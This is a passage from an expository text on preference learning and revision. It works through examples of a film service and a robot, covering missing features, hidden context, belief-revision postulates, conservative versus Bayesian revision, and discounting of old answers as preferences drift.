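These cases suggest how to tell a clumsy demonstration from a missing feature. Imprecision lowers β but leaves one objective ahead of the others, whereas a missing feature can leave no objective ahead. The robot then learns little or nothing about the weights, because at β = 0 the posterior equals the prior. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person should stop and ask for clarification, and that a robot that only receives occasional corrections should ignore the ones it can't explain. Ignoring them keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but a person correcting it to protect themselves from a hot drink would have good reason to object to being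 ignored.

The method has a more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. The more objectives a robot considers, the more likely one is to fit any single correction by accident. This problem is extreme for the film service, because a comparison has only two possible answers and half of all orderings agree with each. The service can therefore detect a missing feature only from a set of answers that no candidate explains well.

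Once a robot detects that its model is missing a feature, it can ask the person to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot asks for feature traces when it can't explain a correction. In each trace, the person moves the robot from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they start with a mug near the laptop and gradually move it away. The value of the feature should fall at every step, so a trace of ten positions gives 45 pairwise comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these traces, and the robot adds it to its objective.

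This takes much less effort than 45 separate answers, but it assumes that the person knows what the robot missed and can demonstrate it in isolation. The first assumption is reasonable just after a correction, since the person presumably had a reason for making it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately, and then the robot learns how to combine them. The paper reports that the resulting reward function worked better in new situations than one that a deep network learned directly from raw measurements. A film service could similarly ask its user to arrange a few films from most to least suitable for children.

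The service can also look for a missing feature without asking anyone to name it, as Katz and colleagues did with the fifth feature in their model of drivers' preferences. That feature improved predictions most for drivers whose choices the original four had explained poorly. The only driver it didn't help was the one whose choices those four already predicted best. The method is a useful diagnostic test because a flexible feature can always fit mistakes in past answers, but it shouldn't help predict new ones unless the old features missed a real pattern.

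### A context that removes the cycle

Sometimes an answer conflicts with the model because the model is missing a fact about the situation. Suppose the user answered a ≻ b and b ≻ c when watching alone, and c ≻ a when choosing a film to watch with their children. These answers don't contradict each other, because the user's ordering could be a-b-c when alone and c-b-a with the children. If the service keeps a separate profile for each situation, a-b-c goes back to 69 per cent for evenings alone. The profile for evenings with the children is much less certain because it is based on only one answer.

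Adding a context can explain away any conflict between an answer and the model. A service could give every conflicting answer its own context and never revise its earlier conclusions, but it would learn little because each new context needs its own answers. A proposed context therefore has to predict something new.

The service can ask the user to choose between the arthouse film and the comedy twice, once for watching alone and once for watching with the children. With a 10 per cent error rate and all orderings equally likely at the start, the original three answers are 2.2 times as probable if the user has a separate ordering for each situation as if they have only one. This is weak evidence, since a single mistaken answer could also explain the cycle. If the user now picks the arthouse film when alone and the comedy with the children, the ratio rises to about 15. If they pick the comedy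 both times, it falls to 0.8, and the service has no reason to keep two profiles.

### Several people treated as one

The same three answers could come from two people who share an account. One has the ordering a-b-c and gives the first two answers, while the other likes comedies best and gives the third, so neither has contradicted themselves. Chatbot developers also combine different people's answers, on a much larger scale, when they train one reward model on answers from many people.

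Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave each answer. They show that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning combines the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

Suppose 60 of 100 users rank the arthouse film first, the biopic second and the comedy third, while the other 40 rank the biopic first, the comedy second and the arthouse film third. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, the arthouse film gets 120 points, the biopic 140 and the comedy 40. The biopic wins, although 60 per cent of users prefer the arthouse film to both of the others.

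A Bradley–Terry model trained on these users' answers gives the same ranking if every pair appears equally often in the training data. At the best fit, each film's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so a film with more wins has a higher score. The fitted model predicts that a user will pick the biopic over the arthouse film 58 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of users would.

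The biopic is a defensible compromise if everyone has to watch the same film, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers never chose this voting rule, and its result can change even when nobody's preferences do. If the comedy leaves the catalogue, the arthouse film beats the biopic by 60 to 40. The result can also depend on which pairs the service asks about most, as with the film cycle earlier. If the service could recommend a different film to each user, the compromise is a mistake, because it leaves 60 per cent of them with their second choice.

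To find out whether this is happening, the service needs to record who gave each answer and repeat some questions. Suppose users split evenly between the arthouse film and the comedy. If they are all indifferent and choose at random, they will give the same answer both times in half of cases. If half prefer the arthouse film and half prefer the comedy, and one answer in ten is wrong, they will give the same answer both times in 82 per cent of cases.

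Pooling causes a subtler error when people agree about the films but differ in how carefully they answer. Suppose two people have the same scores for every film, but one has a rationality coefficient of 3 and the other of 0.5. When two films differ by 1 point, they pick the better one 95 and 62 per cent of the time, respectively. Their pooled answers look like those of one person for whom the films differ by 1.3 points. When the films really differ by 2 points, the pooled answers imply a difference of only 1.9. The mixture doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model even though each person fits it exactly, so the designers might look for a missing feature when none is missing.

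*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by giving each person their own rationality coefficient. It also finds that a less reliable person can be the better one to ask. Someone who never makes mistakes will always choose the better film, however small the difference, but someone who sometimes confuses films of similar value will make more mistakes when the gap is small, which helps the agent estimate its size. The method assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences and that the agent already knows how reliable each person is. If people's preferences differ, the agent will mistake unusual tastes for carelessness and wrongly give those answers less weight.

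## Restoring consistency when answers contradict each other

Suppose the film service has looked for the cause of the answer c ≻ a and found no slip, missing context or second user. Its profile still contains a ≻ b and b ≻ c, so it must drop at least one of the three comparisons to restore consistency. Logicians have mostly studied the case where the new answer must be kept and only old comparisons can be dropped. A designer who doesn't trust the new answer enough to always keep it needs a way to weigh all the comparisons against each other.

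### Rules for accepting a new answer

Work on restoring consistency usually starts from the AGM theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. Belief revision theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences (Hansson 2026, *Logic of Belief Revision*). Adding or removing one sentence can force changes to others, for instance to keep the set consistent. Theorists propose postulates, conditions that any rational way of making these changes should meet, and prove which procedures meet them.

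Haret and Wallner adapt the postulates to preferences. In words, they are roughly as follows:

- The revised profile includes the new answer.
- If the new answer fits the old profile, the agent simply adds it.
- If the new answer is consistent in itself, so is the revised profile.
- Two profiles or answers with the same meaning lead to the same result, however someone has worded them.
- If some of the orderings left after accepting one answer also fit a second answer, then accepting both answers at once leaves exactly those orderings.

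They prove that a procedure meets these postulates exactly when it ranks all possible orderings by how close they are to the old profile and, when an answer arrives, keeps the highest-ranked orderings that include it. In this ranking, the orderings that satisfy the old profile are tied for first place.

The postulates don't specify how to rank the orderings that contradict the old profile, so they allow some very poor procedures. One treats all such orderings as equally bad. When the user answers c ≻ a, it keeps all three orderings that put the comedy above the arthouse film, including the one that contradicts both of the user's earlier answers. This procedure meets every postulate, but after a single conflict it discards everything else the user said about these films.

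### Counting reversed pairs

A more sensible procedure measures how far each ordering is from the old one. The usual measure is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two orderings put in opposite orders. The old ordering, a-b-c, contains the pairs a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ≻ c. Three orderings include the new answer:

| New ordering | Pairs reversed | Old answer it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| c-a-b | 2 (a and c, b and c) | a ≻ b |
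| b-c-a | 2 (a and c, a and b) | b ≻ c |
| c-b-a | 3 (all of them) | neither |

The procedure keeps c-a-b and b-c-a and excludes c-b-a, which seems right because the user's new answer gives no reason to abandon both old ones. The service can also use this result to choose its next question. The two remaining orderings disagree about whether the arthouse film beats the biopic and whether the biopic beats the comedy, so a reliable answer to either question would decide between them.

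Bayesian updating also favoured these two orderings once the user had repeated the answer c ≻ a, but it left 11 per cent of the probability on the other four because the new answer could be a mistake. It also accounts for how much evidence supports each old comparison. Suppose the user had chosen the arthouse film over the biopic five times and the biopic over the comedy only once. If one answer in ten is wrong, c-a-b is 6,561 times as probable as b-c-a. The two are still tied by Kendall distance, which depends only on the old ranking and not on the answers behind it.

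### Why the result does not fit in one profile

The old profile was a list of comparisons, a ≻ b and b ≻ c, but no such list can describe the revised profile. The only comparison that c-a-b and b-c-a share is c ≻ a, and a profile containing just c ≻ a also allows c-b-a, which the procedure had excluded. Adding a ≻ b would rule out b-c-a, and adding b ≻ c would rule out c-a-b. The service has learned that the user prefers the comedy to the arthouse film and that at least one of the old answers still holds. Expressing this requires "or", but the comparisons in a list are joined only by "and".

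Haret and Wallner prove that the problem doesn't depend on the Kendall distance. They consider any distance that meets four conditions:

- It is the same in both directions.
- It doesn't change when the films swap names.
- It is larger whenever more pairs are reversed.
- It ignores parts at the beginning or end that the two orderings share.

In the proof for three films, a, b and c are renamed c, a and b, which turns a-b-c into c-a-b and b-c-a into a-b-c. The distance from a-b-c to b-c-a must therefore equal the distance from c-a-b to a-b-c, so b-c-a and c-a-b are equally far from the old ordering, a-b-c. Both are closer to it than c-b-a, which reverses more pairs. Any distance of this kind leaves the same two orderings, and no single list describes them.

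This causes difficulties when the next answer arrives, because the procedure takes a single list of comparisons but produces a set of lists, so it cannot take its own output as input. If the service avoids this by storing only c ≻ a, it loses information. If the user next answers b ≻ a, a service that had kept both orderings would be left with b-c-a, but one that had kept only c ≻ a could not determine whether the biopic beats the comedy. Haret and Wallner conjecture that the forgetful procedure, which discards the old profile after any conflict, is the only one of their set-based procedures whose result always fits in a single list. For a film service, storing a set of orderings seems much better than discarding the old profile, at least while the number of films is small.

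### Ranking the old comparisons

A streaming service that has to show films in one sequence may need a single ordering immediately. For this case, Haret and Wallner use a second procedure, in which the agent ranks the old comparisons by which it would give up first.

Suppose the old ordering is a-b-c-d, where d is a documentary, and the user answers c ≻ a. The procedure starts with the new answer and the old comparisons that cannot form a cycle with it. Here these are a ≻ d, b ≻ d and c ≻ d, since the new answer does not affect the documentary. The procedure then considers the comparisons between neighbours in the old ordering, from highest priority to lowest. If a ≻ b comes first, the procedure adds it. It then skips b ≻ c, which would complete the cycle a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a. Since c ≻ d is already included, the result is c-a-b-d. If b ≻ c had ranked above a ≻ b, the result would have been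 b-c-a-d.

The rules for this procedure resemble the earlier postulates, but they also require the revised ordering to use only the new answer, comparisons from the old ordering, and whatever follows from them. This excludes c-b-a in the three-film case, because neither c ≻ b nor b ≻ a appears in the old ordering or the new answer. The ordering c-a-b also puts the comedy above the biopic, but this follows from c ≻ a and a ≻ b. Haret and Wallner prove that any procedure that obeys their rules behaves as if it had a ranking of the old comparisons, even if nobody wrote one down.

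A designer can find the ranking by forcing the procedure to choose between comparisons. To test whether it gives priority to a ≻ b or c ≻ d in the ordering a-b-c-d, the designer can revise the ordering by b ≻ c and d ≻ a. Keeping both old comparisons would then complete a cycle through all four films, so the procedure has to drop one of the two comparisons. This test could be useful for checking a system that someone else built, since it shows which of the user's statements the system drops first.

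If two comparisons have equal priority and cannot both stay, Haret and Wallner's 2021 version drops both. In the film cycle, that leaves only c ≻ a, with the biopic unranked. They give two simple ways of setting priorities as proofs of concept. One ranks all comparisons equally, and the other favors comparisons nearer the top of the list, which would produce c-a-b. Neither has much to do with what the user cares about. Their stated aim is to make the agent's choices coherent, and they do not claim to identify the right ones.

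A film service could set the priorities by counting how often the user had confirmed each comparison. It would also have to be careful about assigning priorities only to comparisons between neighbours in the ranking. Haret and Wallner do this because such a comparison cannot be inferred from the others by transitivity, so it probably came from something the user said. This reasoning holds if the ranking was built only from comparisons. If the service built it from scores based on film features, the user may never have compared the neighbours, and may have directly compared films further apart.

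### When a second answer changes the choice

The last postulate in the earlier list requires an agent to make the same choice about an old comparison when further information is irrelevant to it. Haret and Wallner found that preferences can violate such requirements for a reason that does not arise in ordinary belief revision.

Suppose an agent holds the ordering 1-2-3-4 and is most reluctant to give up 1 ≻ 2, then 2 ≻ 3, then 3 ≻ 4. If a person answers 4 ≻ 1, the agent can keep 1 ≻ 2 and 2 ≻ 3 but must drop 3 ≻ 4, so the new ordering is 4-1-2-3.

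Suppose the person gives two answers at once, 4 ≻ 1 and 3 ≻ 1. Neither answer directly settles any of the three comparisons between neighbours, and the agent again keeps 1 ≻ 2. Adding 2 ≻ 3 would now create the cycle 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1, so the agent skips it. Without 2 ≻ 3, it can add 3 ≻ 4, which gives the order 3-4-1-2. The agent has kept the comparison with the lowest priority after dropping one with a higher priority.

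Haret and Wallner solve this by applying the requirement only when the two answers are coordinated. Roughly, this means that any group of disputed comparisons that can stay alongside the first answer can also stay when the agent adds the second, provided neither answer directly settles any of them. In the example, 1 ≻ 2 and 2 ≻ 3 can both stay alongside 4 ≻ 1, but not once the agent adds 3 ≻ 1, so the answers are not coordinated. Haret and Wallner prove that their priority procedure is guaranteed to meet the requirement exactly when the answers are coordinated, and argue that the uncoordinated answers themselves are not at fault.

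The example is more worrying for a service that updates after every answer, because the service can lose a preference that no later answer contradicts. Suppose the answer 4 ≻ 1 arrives on Monday and the service stores 4-1-2-3. On Tuesday the person answers 3 ≻ 1. If the service again keeps 1 ≻ 2, it ends up with 4-3-1-2. Had both answers arrived on Monday, it would have had 3-4-1-2, which preserves the person's earlier preference for 3 over 4. When a service stores only its latest conclusions, the result depends on the order of the answers, as with Elo ratings. The service can avoid this by keeping the original comparisons and their priorities, and repeating the whole revision each time.

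### Hansson, Bradley and the three restaurants

So far, "giving up as little as possible" has meant reversing few pairs or keeping the comparisons with the highest priority. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, asks why an agent should want to give up little, and compares two models of how preferences change, an AGM-style model by Sven Ove Hansson and a Bayesian model by Richard Bradley.

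His main example has the same structure as the film cycle. A woman prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the menus, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. She has learned nothing that would change her other beliefs, so the only task is to make her preferences consistent again.

Hansson's model requires the revised preferences to include the new one and otherwise to be as similar as possible to the old ones. It measures similarity by counting the comparisons that appear in one set but not the other. Each reversed pair counts twice, because one comparison is lost and another is gained. Suppose the original ranking is Afghan-Bangladeshi-Chinese and the new preference places Chinese above Afghan. Chinese-Afghan-Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi-Chinese-Afghan each differ from the original by four, and Chinese-Bangladeshi-Afghan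 differs by six, so the model rejects the last. Hansson also lets the modeller mark some preferences to be changed last.

Bradley's model gives every proposition a probability and a desirability, which works like a utility. When the desirabilities of some possibilities change and the person's beliefs do not, the model updates everything that depends on them:

v*(X) = v(X) + sum over i of (v*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)) × p(Aᵢ | X).

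Here v and v* are the old and new desirabilities, the Aᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one is true, and p(Aᵢ | X) is the probability of Aᵢ if X is true. Suppose someone has a voucher for a surprise meal, with a 60 per cent chance of the Chinese restaurant and a 40 per cent chance of the Afghan one. If the Chinese restaurant becomes 2 points more desirable, the voucher becomes 1.2 points more desirable.

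The formula is useful for the voucher but not for the restaurants themselves. If X is the Bangladeshi restaurant, the formula only sets its new desirability equal to itself. The modeller has to supply the new desirabilities of all three restaurants, and can choose any that put the Chinese above the Afghan. Bradley's model therefore allows all three orderings, including the one that completely reverses the original order.

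Grüne-Yanoff gives the example of his favourite lunch spot, whose menu has 23 items. If he reverses his preference between two of them, he wants to know how this affects his other preferences. The items form 253 pairs, so he has 252 other pairs to consider. Hansson's model gives some guidance about these, while Bradley's requires new desirabilities for every item before it can be applied.

### The case for conservatism

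Under Grüne-Yanoff's principle of conservatism, a person is justified in keeping a preference as long as it is consistent with their other preferences and nothing defeats it. A preference is defeated when the person has reasons against it that are at least as good as the reasons for it, and can drop it without creating an inconsistency.

Changing preferences takes effort. People have to work out what else must change and then act on the new preferences, which can be very hard with appetites or addictions. Preferences also store the results of past reasoning. Someone may have forgotten why they came to prefer one restaurant, but keeping the preference means they don't have to work it out again. Finally, stable preferences are part of a person's identity and make long-term planning possible.

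These arguments are about people changing their own preferences, and they apply less well to an agent changing its model of someone else. Rewriting a film profile takes almost no effort, and the profile is not part of anyone's identity. The second argument still applies, since the old comparisons are evidence about the user that the service would have to collect again. Another reason for conservative revision, which Grüne-Yanoff does not give, is that people may tend to change their own minds conservatively. If they do, a conservative revision is the best guess about what they now prefer. Designers could test this tendency by asking people about other pairs after they reverse their preference on one.

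How conservative a revision is also depends on how the modeller measures change. Grüne-Yanoff tries two ways of adding conservatism to Bradley's model. The first counts how many options need a new desirability, and the second adds up how far the desirabilities move. With desirabilities of 3, 2 and 1, the total movement is 4 points for all three restaurant orderings, so the second measure cannot rule out the ordering that reverses every pair.

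The first measure gives the right result for the restaurants but fails with four options, A-B-C-D. If the person comes to prefer C to A, it treats moving A from first place to last as one of the smallest changes, because only A needs a new desirability. But that move reverses three pairs, when reversing two would be enough. Measuring total movement fails on a different change, because it treats swapping A and C as one of the smallest, although this also reverses three pairs. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting pairs is the best measure, since it is giving up individual preferences that takes a person effort.

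He also concedes that counting pairs can miss a good reason to change more preferences. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar because both have a Pakistani chef. Someone who comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to one of them probably prefers it to the other too. Grüne-Yanoff takes this to favour Chinese-Bangladeshi-Afghan, the ordering that Hansson's model rules out. But Chinese-Afghan-Bangladeshi fits the reason just as well, and it keeps the old preference for the Afghan restaurant over the Bangladeshi. The example seems to favour one of Hansson's two answers over the other, not to show that both are wrong. His broader point still stands, because a rule such as "if this preference changes, that one should too" is hard to express in Hansson's model. A utility function with a feature for the chef would link the two preferences automatically.

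### Keeping what the person said apart from what the agent inferred

Another of Grüne-Yanoff's cases bears on what a service should store. Suppose two users have both said they prefer an arthouse film to a biopic (a ≻ b) and the biopic to a comedy (b ≻ c). The second user has also said they prefer the arthouse film to the comedy (a ≻ c). Both users then reverse their preference between the biopic and the comedy (c ≻ b), and later between the arthouse film and the biopic (b ≻ a).

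For the first user, the service replaces each old answer with its opposite, leaving c ≻ b and b ≻ a, which together give the order c-b-a. The second user's profile still contains a ≻ c, which forms a cycle with the other two answers. The smallest changes that remove the cycle lead to either c-b-a or b-a-c.

If the service had stored a complete ranking for the first user, it would have inferred a ≻ c and tried to preserve it. It would then have found a conflict in the user's answers, even though the user had never compared the arthouse film with the comedy. Grüne-Yanoff argues that a preference someone doesn't hold cannot be a reason to give up one they do hold. Bradley's model cannot distinguish held preferences from inferred ones, because desirabilities of 3, 2 and 1 rank the first film above the third whether or not the person compared them. Hansson's model can, provided that it requires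 preferences only to be free of cycles, not transitive. Designers should label each comparison as stated or inferred, and work out the inferred ones again after every revision.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the criticism applies to Bradley's model but not to Bayesian methods in general. In Bradley's model, someone has to supply the new desirabilities. An agent learning about a person instead receives an answer and uses the posterior over orderings to draw conclusions about all the other pairs. It needs no measure of similarity, because the old answers count as evidence and keep the model close to the old ordering until stronger evidence arrives. Grüne-Yanoff himself acknowledges that the Bayesian model contains relevant information about degrees of belief and desire that the AGM model lacks.

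The reply is strong for an agent that is unsure of preferences that stay the same. It is weaker for the woman choosing a restaurant, because her earlier answers were correct when she gave them and shouldn't be treated as possible mistakes. To describe a real change of mind, a Bayesian has to specify how likely each new ordering is, given the old one. Suppose each reversed pair makes an ordering a third as likely. Once she prefers the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan, the two orderings with two reversed pairs have a probability of 43 per cent each, and the one with three has 14 per cent. This model also assumes conservatism in how people change, but it gives the larger change a small probability instead of ruling it out.

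Two recent papers from Lingnan University in Hong Kong examine more formally how the approaches are related. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) treats some preferences as anchors, which the agent trusts more than others and holds fixed when it revises. It proves that when an agent learns that an event has happened, minimal change can give exactly the same preferences as Bayes' rule. For this, the anchors must be the agent's earlier conditional preferences and its preferences between outcomes that don't depend on events.

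For example, someone may prefer an outdoor concert to the cinema overall, but prefer the cinema if it rains. If they anchor on the conditional preference, meaning they trust it more, they go to the cinema when it rains, as Bayes' rule recommends. Someone who anchors on the overall preference for the concert may have to revise what they would want in the rain. According to the paper, anchoring on overall preferences leads to systematic departures from Bayesian updating.

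The related *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026) considers people who have a set of probabilities for an event because they cannot settle on one. The standard rule updates each probability in the set separately, which can force people to drop a preference that a minimal change would have let them keep. It can also make their probabilities less precise after they learn something, which statisticians call dilation. Treating the right judgements about likelihood as fixed can prevent dilation. When people have precise probabilities, minimal change can again reproduce Bayes' rule under suitable conditions.

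Neither result shows whether the film service should choose c-a-b or b-c-a, because both papers are about learning facts and the service has learned a new preference. They do suggest that "minimal change" and "Bayesian" are not really rival answers. The disagreement is about which commitments to hold fixed, and that has to be decided before applying either method.

A revision rule can change beliefs too little. In *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, Liberatore (2023) examines natural revision, a well-known rule that changes beliefs as little as possible. He argues that it is so conservative that it treats new information as holding only under current conditions. This is right in some cases and wrong in others. If a film service's user wants a comedy tonight because they are tired, the service should not conclude that they always prefer comedies to arthouse films.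 But if the user has described their tastes in general, a rule that limits the answer to present circumstances has not really accepted it.

### When no answer has priority

The AGM methods described so far all assume that the new answer should take precedence over earlier ones. Haret and Wallner say that it comes from an "authoritative source", and their examples include a moral commitment that overrides an inclination. A click on a film is less authoritative. After the first c ≻ a, the Bayesian model gave only a 63 per cent chance that the user really preferred the comedy, so a service that had to accept the answer would have been wrong more than a third of the time. Repeating the question before revising removes much of the problem, but it still gives the old and new answers different priority.

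Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved that choices alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their errors, proposed a more even-handed approach in a 2019 research agenda. He starts from partial preferences, his term for the comparisons people make in their own mental models between situations that differ in some respect, with everything else left in the background. For example, someone may think that a quieter street would be nicer without having considered the rent. Each person has many partial preferences, which often conflict. Armstrong proposes weighting each one by how strongly the person holds it and combining them into a single utility function. The person's preferences about their own preferences also help determine the result.

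This approach gives the latest comparison no special treatment. The simplest way to combine weighted comparisons is to add half of each comparison's weight to the preferred film's score and subtract half from the other's. If all three comparisons in the film cycle have equal weight, every film scores zero and the service ranks none above another. If c ≻ a has twice the weight of the others, perhaps because the user gave that answer twice, the service ranks c first, b second and a third.

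| Comparison | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b, weight 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | |
| b ≻ c, weight 1 | | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| c ≻ a, weight 2 | −1.0 | | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

The result is c-b-a. Minimal change rules out only this ordering, because it contradicts both of the user's old answers, and the Bayesian model gives it a probability of only 5 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same four answers also produces c-b-a, so the result is not specific to this simple sum.

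This happens because adding scores averages the possibilities. The two most probable orderings are c-a-b and b-c-a. The comedy is first in one and second in the other, the biopic is third and first, and the arthouse film is second and third. On average, the comedy comes first, the biopic second and the arthouse film last. This order, c-b-a, is probably not what the user prefers, but it is a reasonable hedge when arranging films on a screen. If the true ordering is either of the two most probable ones, c-b-a puts one pair in the wrong order, whereas showing the other probable ordering gets two pairs wrong. A service that adds weighted comparisons should therefore not treat the resulting order as something it has learned about the user.

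Another method is to choose the ordering that contradicts the least total weight. In a single cycle, this means dropping the lightest comparison. In the table, a ≻ b and b ≻ c tie for lightest, so the service again gets c-a-b and b-c-a. Bayesian updating finds the same orderings if the weights count independent answers with a fixed error rate. With many films and overlapping cycles, finding the best ordering can take an impractical amount of computation, which is one reason designers often add scores instead.

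### Where the weights come from

Both ways of combining comparisons depend on the weights, which may measure either how certain it is that the user has a preference or how much the preference matters to them. Counting answers measures only the certainty. A user may have said ten times that they prefer films with subtitles to dubbed ones, and once that they don't want to see cruelty to animals. That doesn't make subtitles ten times as important to them, because the count mostly reflects how often the service asked.

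Designers could try to solve this by putting every preference on the same scale before adding them, but the scale can change when the user's preferences haven't. Suppose a service scores length from 1 for its shortest film, at 80 minutes, to 0 for its longest, at 180 minutes. It scores subtitled films 1 and dubbed films 0, and counts length twice as heavily. Being 60 minutes shorter is then worth 1.2 points and subtitles are worth 1, so a dubbed film of 90 minutes beats a subtitled film of 150. If the service adds a 280-minute film, the length scale has to run from 80 to 280 minutes. Being 60 minutes shorter is then worth only 0.6 points, so the subtitled film wins, even if the user has no interest in the new film.

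Dividing preferences up differently can also change the result. If the service records "dislikes long films" and "dislikes finishing late" as two preferences, it may count the same wish twice. Asking people for the weights directly helps, but they find the necessary comparisons hard, and some of their values may have no common scale.

People's preferences about their own preferences are another possible source of weights. Someone may keep choosing comedies but wish they preferred arthouse films. Haret and Wallner mention conflicts of this kind as a reason to study revision, and in their framework the wish would take priority, so the preference for comedies would have to change. Under Armstrong's approach, the wish is one consideration among others, and a strong enough taste for comedies can outweigh it. That seems closer to how people treat such wishes, since most do not want every resolution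 enforced. But the designer must then decide how much a wish should count against a habit, which cannot be determined by collecting more film choices.

The two approaches suit different kinds of statement. If a user sets a rule, such as no violent films when the children are watching, the service should accept it and let it override any older comparisons that conflict with it, because the user has the authority to set the rule and did so deliberately. An ordinary choice between two films deserves less deference, so the service can treat the new answer and the old ones as evidence, keep every ordering that remains plausible, and ask the user about the pair on which those orderings disagree.

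## Deciding how long old answers should count

Suppose a user chose the arthouse film over the comedy twelve times last year and has since come to prefer comedies. If the film service gives every answer equal weight, the user has to choose the comedy thirteen times before the profile favors comedies. If the service forgets old answers quickly, the profile changes sooner. But a few odd choices can also overturn it, and the service loses old answers that are still true.

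### Discounting and sliding windows

Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of every stored answer by a fixed factor each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the newest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and an answer ten steps old 0.35. After the twelve choices of the arthouse film, five choices of the comedy don't change the profile, because the old answers have a combined weight of 4.2 and the new ones 4.1. A sixth choice puts the comedy ahead, 4.7 to 3.8.

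The drawback is that, however many answers the user gives, the discounted record is never more informative than (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19 equally weighted answers. The table shows the effect for a user who mildly prefers the arthouse film and picks it 60 per cent of the time. The third column assumes a long record in which the user always chose the arthouse film.

| Discount factor | Equivalent number of equal answers | Comedy choices needed to reverse a long record | Chance of getting a 60 per cent preference the wrong way round |
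|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 7 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 39 | 14 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 199 | 69 | 0.2% |

A sliding window counts the most recent answers equally and ignores the rest. A window of 19 answers is as precise as a discount factor of 0.9, but it takes ten comedy choices instead of seven to reverse a long record. However, after 19 new answers the window contains none of the old ones, while discounting still gives them 14 per cent of the weight.

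Both methods treat age as the only sign that an answer is out of date. If a user said they disliked a horror film and then answered fifty questions about other films, the answer about horror now has a weight of about 0.005, although nothing has contradicted it. Old tastes can also return. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) cites evidence that people's taste in music varies with the time of year, so a short memory would lose last winter's answers just as they became useful again. The service can reduce these problems by discounting an answer only when the user answers new questions about similar films.

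*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applied discounting to language models by adapting direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons, without a separate reward model, by making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Ordinary DPO treats outdated answers as noise. The adapted version multiplies each answer's loss by a discount for its age.

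In the first simulation, preferences stayed fixed for a third of the time, changed gradually for another third, and then stayed fixed again. Discounting and sliding windows both predicted the final preferences much better than ordinary DPO. Discounting needed fewer training steps than sliding windows, even when the window matched the length of the last period.

The researchers then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on survey opinions that shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. With discounting, the model predicted the latest opinions with over 60 per cent accuracy, against about 55 per cent for methods that ignored dates. In other tests, where most of the preferences reversed suddenly near the end, the gap reached about 20 percentage points. With no drift, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO. However, the researchers created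 all the drift themselves. For one dataset, they also set the discount factor using the date of the change, which a real service would not know.

### Modelling change and detecting it

Designers can specify how preferences change and use Bayes' rule to work out how much old answers should count, instead of choosing a discount factor. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance before each answer that the user's preference between the two films has reversed, and one answer in ten is wrong. After twelve choices of the arthouse film, the probability that the user still prefers it is 99.9 per cent. One choice of the comedy lowers this to 91 per cent, a second to 50 and a third to 10. If the user instead goes back to the arthouse film after choosing the comedy once, the probability rises to 99 per cent, so a single wrong answer has little lasting effect.

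This model reacts faster than discounting, yet its predictions are more certain while the answers agree. But the results depend on the assumed rate of change. If the chance of a reversal were 5 per cent, two comedy choices would lower the probability to 16 per cent instead of 50. The model also assumes that tastes change suddenly, whereas the Kalman filter described earlier allows for small changes between answers.

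Son and colleagues avoid assuming any particular pattern of change. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the scores can change over time, and assume only that the total change over T time steps is at most B. For a simple class of policies with d parameters, they derive a limit on the expected loss when the discount factor is

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)).

When preferences drift more, the model should forget old answers faster. In the first simulation, the formula gives a factor of about 0.94. A designer who doesn't know B has to guess it. The limit also falls slowly as data accumulate. Halving it takes about sixteen times as many answers, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences don't change.

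Another approach is to count every answer in full until there are signs of a change. One method from Kolpaczki and colleagues keeps a window of recent answers for each pair of options and compares the number of wins in the two halves of the window. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program discards what it has learned and starts again.

Suppose the service keeps a user's last 20 choices between the arthouse film and the comedy, and resets the profile if the number of arthouse picks in the older ten and the newer ten differs by five or more. The chance of a false alarm at any one check is about 0.1 per cent for a user who steadily picks the arthouse film 90 per cent of the time, but 4 per cent for a user who likes both films equally. If the first user's taste reverses, about seven new answers are enough to trigger the reset. A catalogue of a hundred films would need 4,950 of these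 20-answer windows, one for each pair, and the service would have to use some of its questions to fill them.

Starting again from nothing discards what was learned about preferences that haven't changed. Kolpaczki and colleagues' second method, Beat the Winner Reset, keeps a little more. The current favourite faces one challenger at a time, and whichever first reaches a target number of wins is the favourite for the next round. The target rises each time the favourite survives. When the favourite loses a round, the target returns to its starting value, but this reset doesn't affect the queue of challengers. If the best option wins at least 80 per cent of its comparisons, the target is 7 wins in the first round and 19 in the tenth.

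A film service could make the reset more selective. If the alarm concerns comedies, the service could multiply the weight of old answers about comedies by 0.1 and leave the rest of the profile unchanged. If the alarm turns out to be false, the service could restore the old weights, provided it has kept the answers.

### When new training overwrites old preferences

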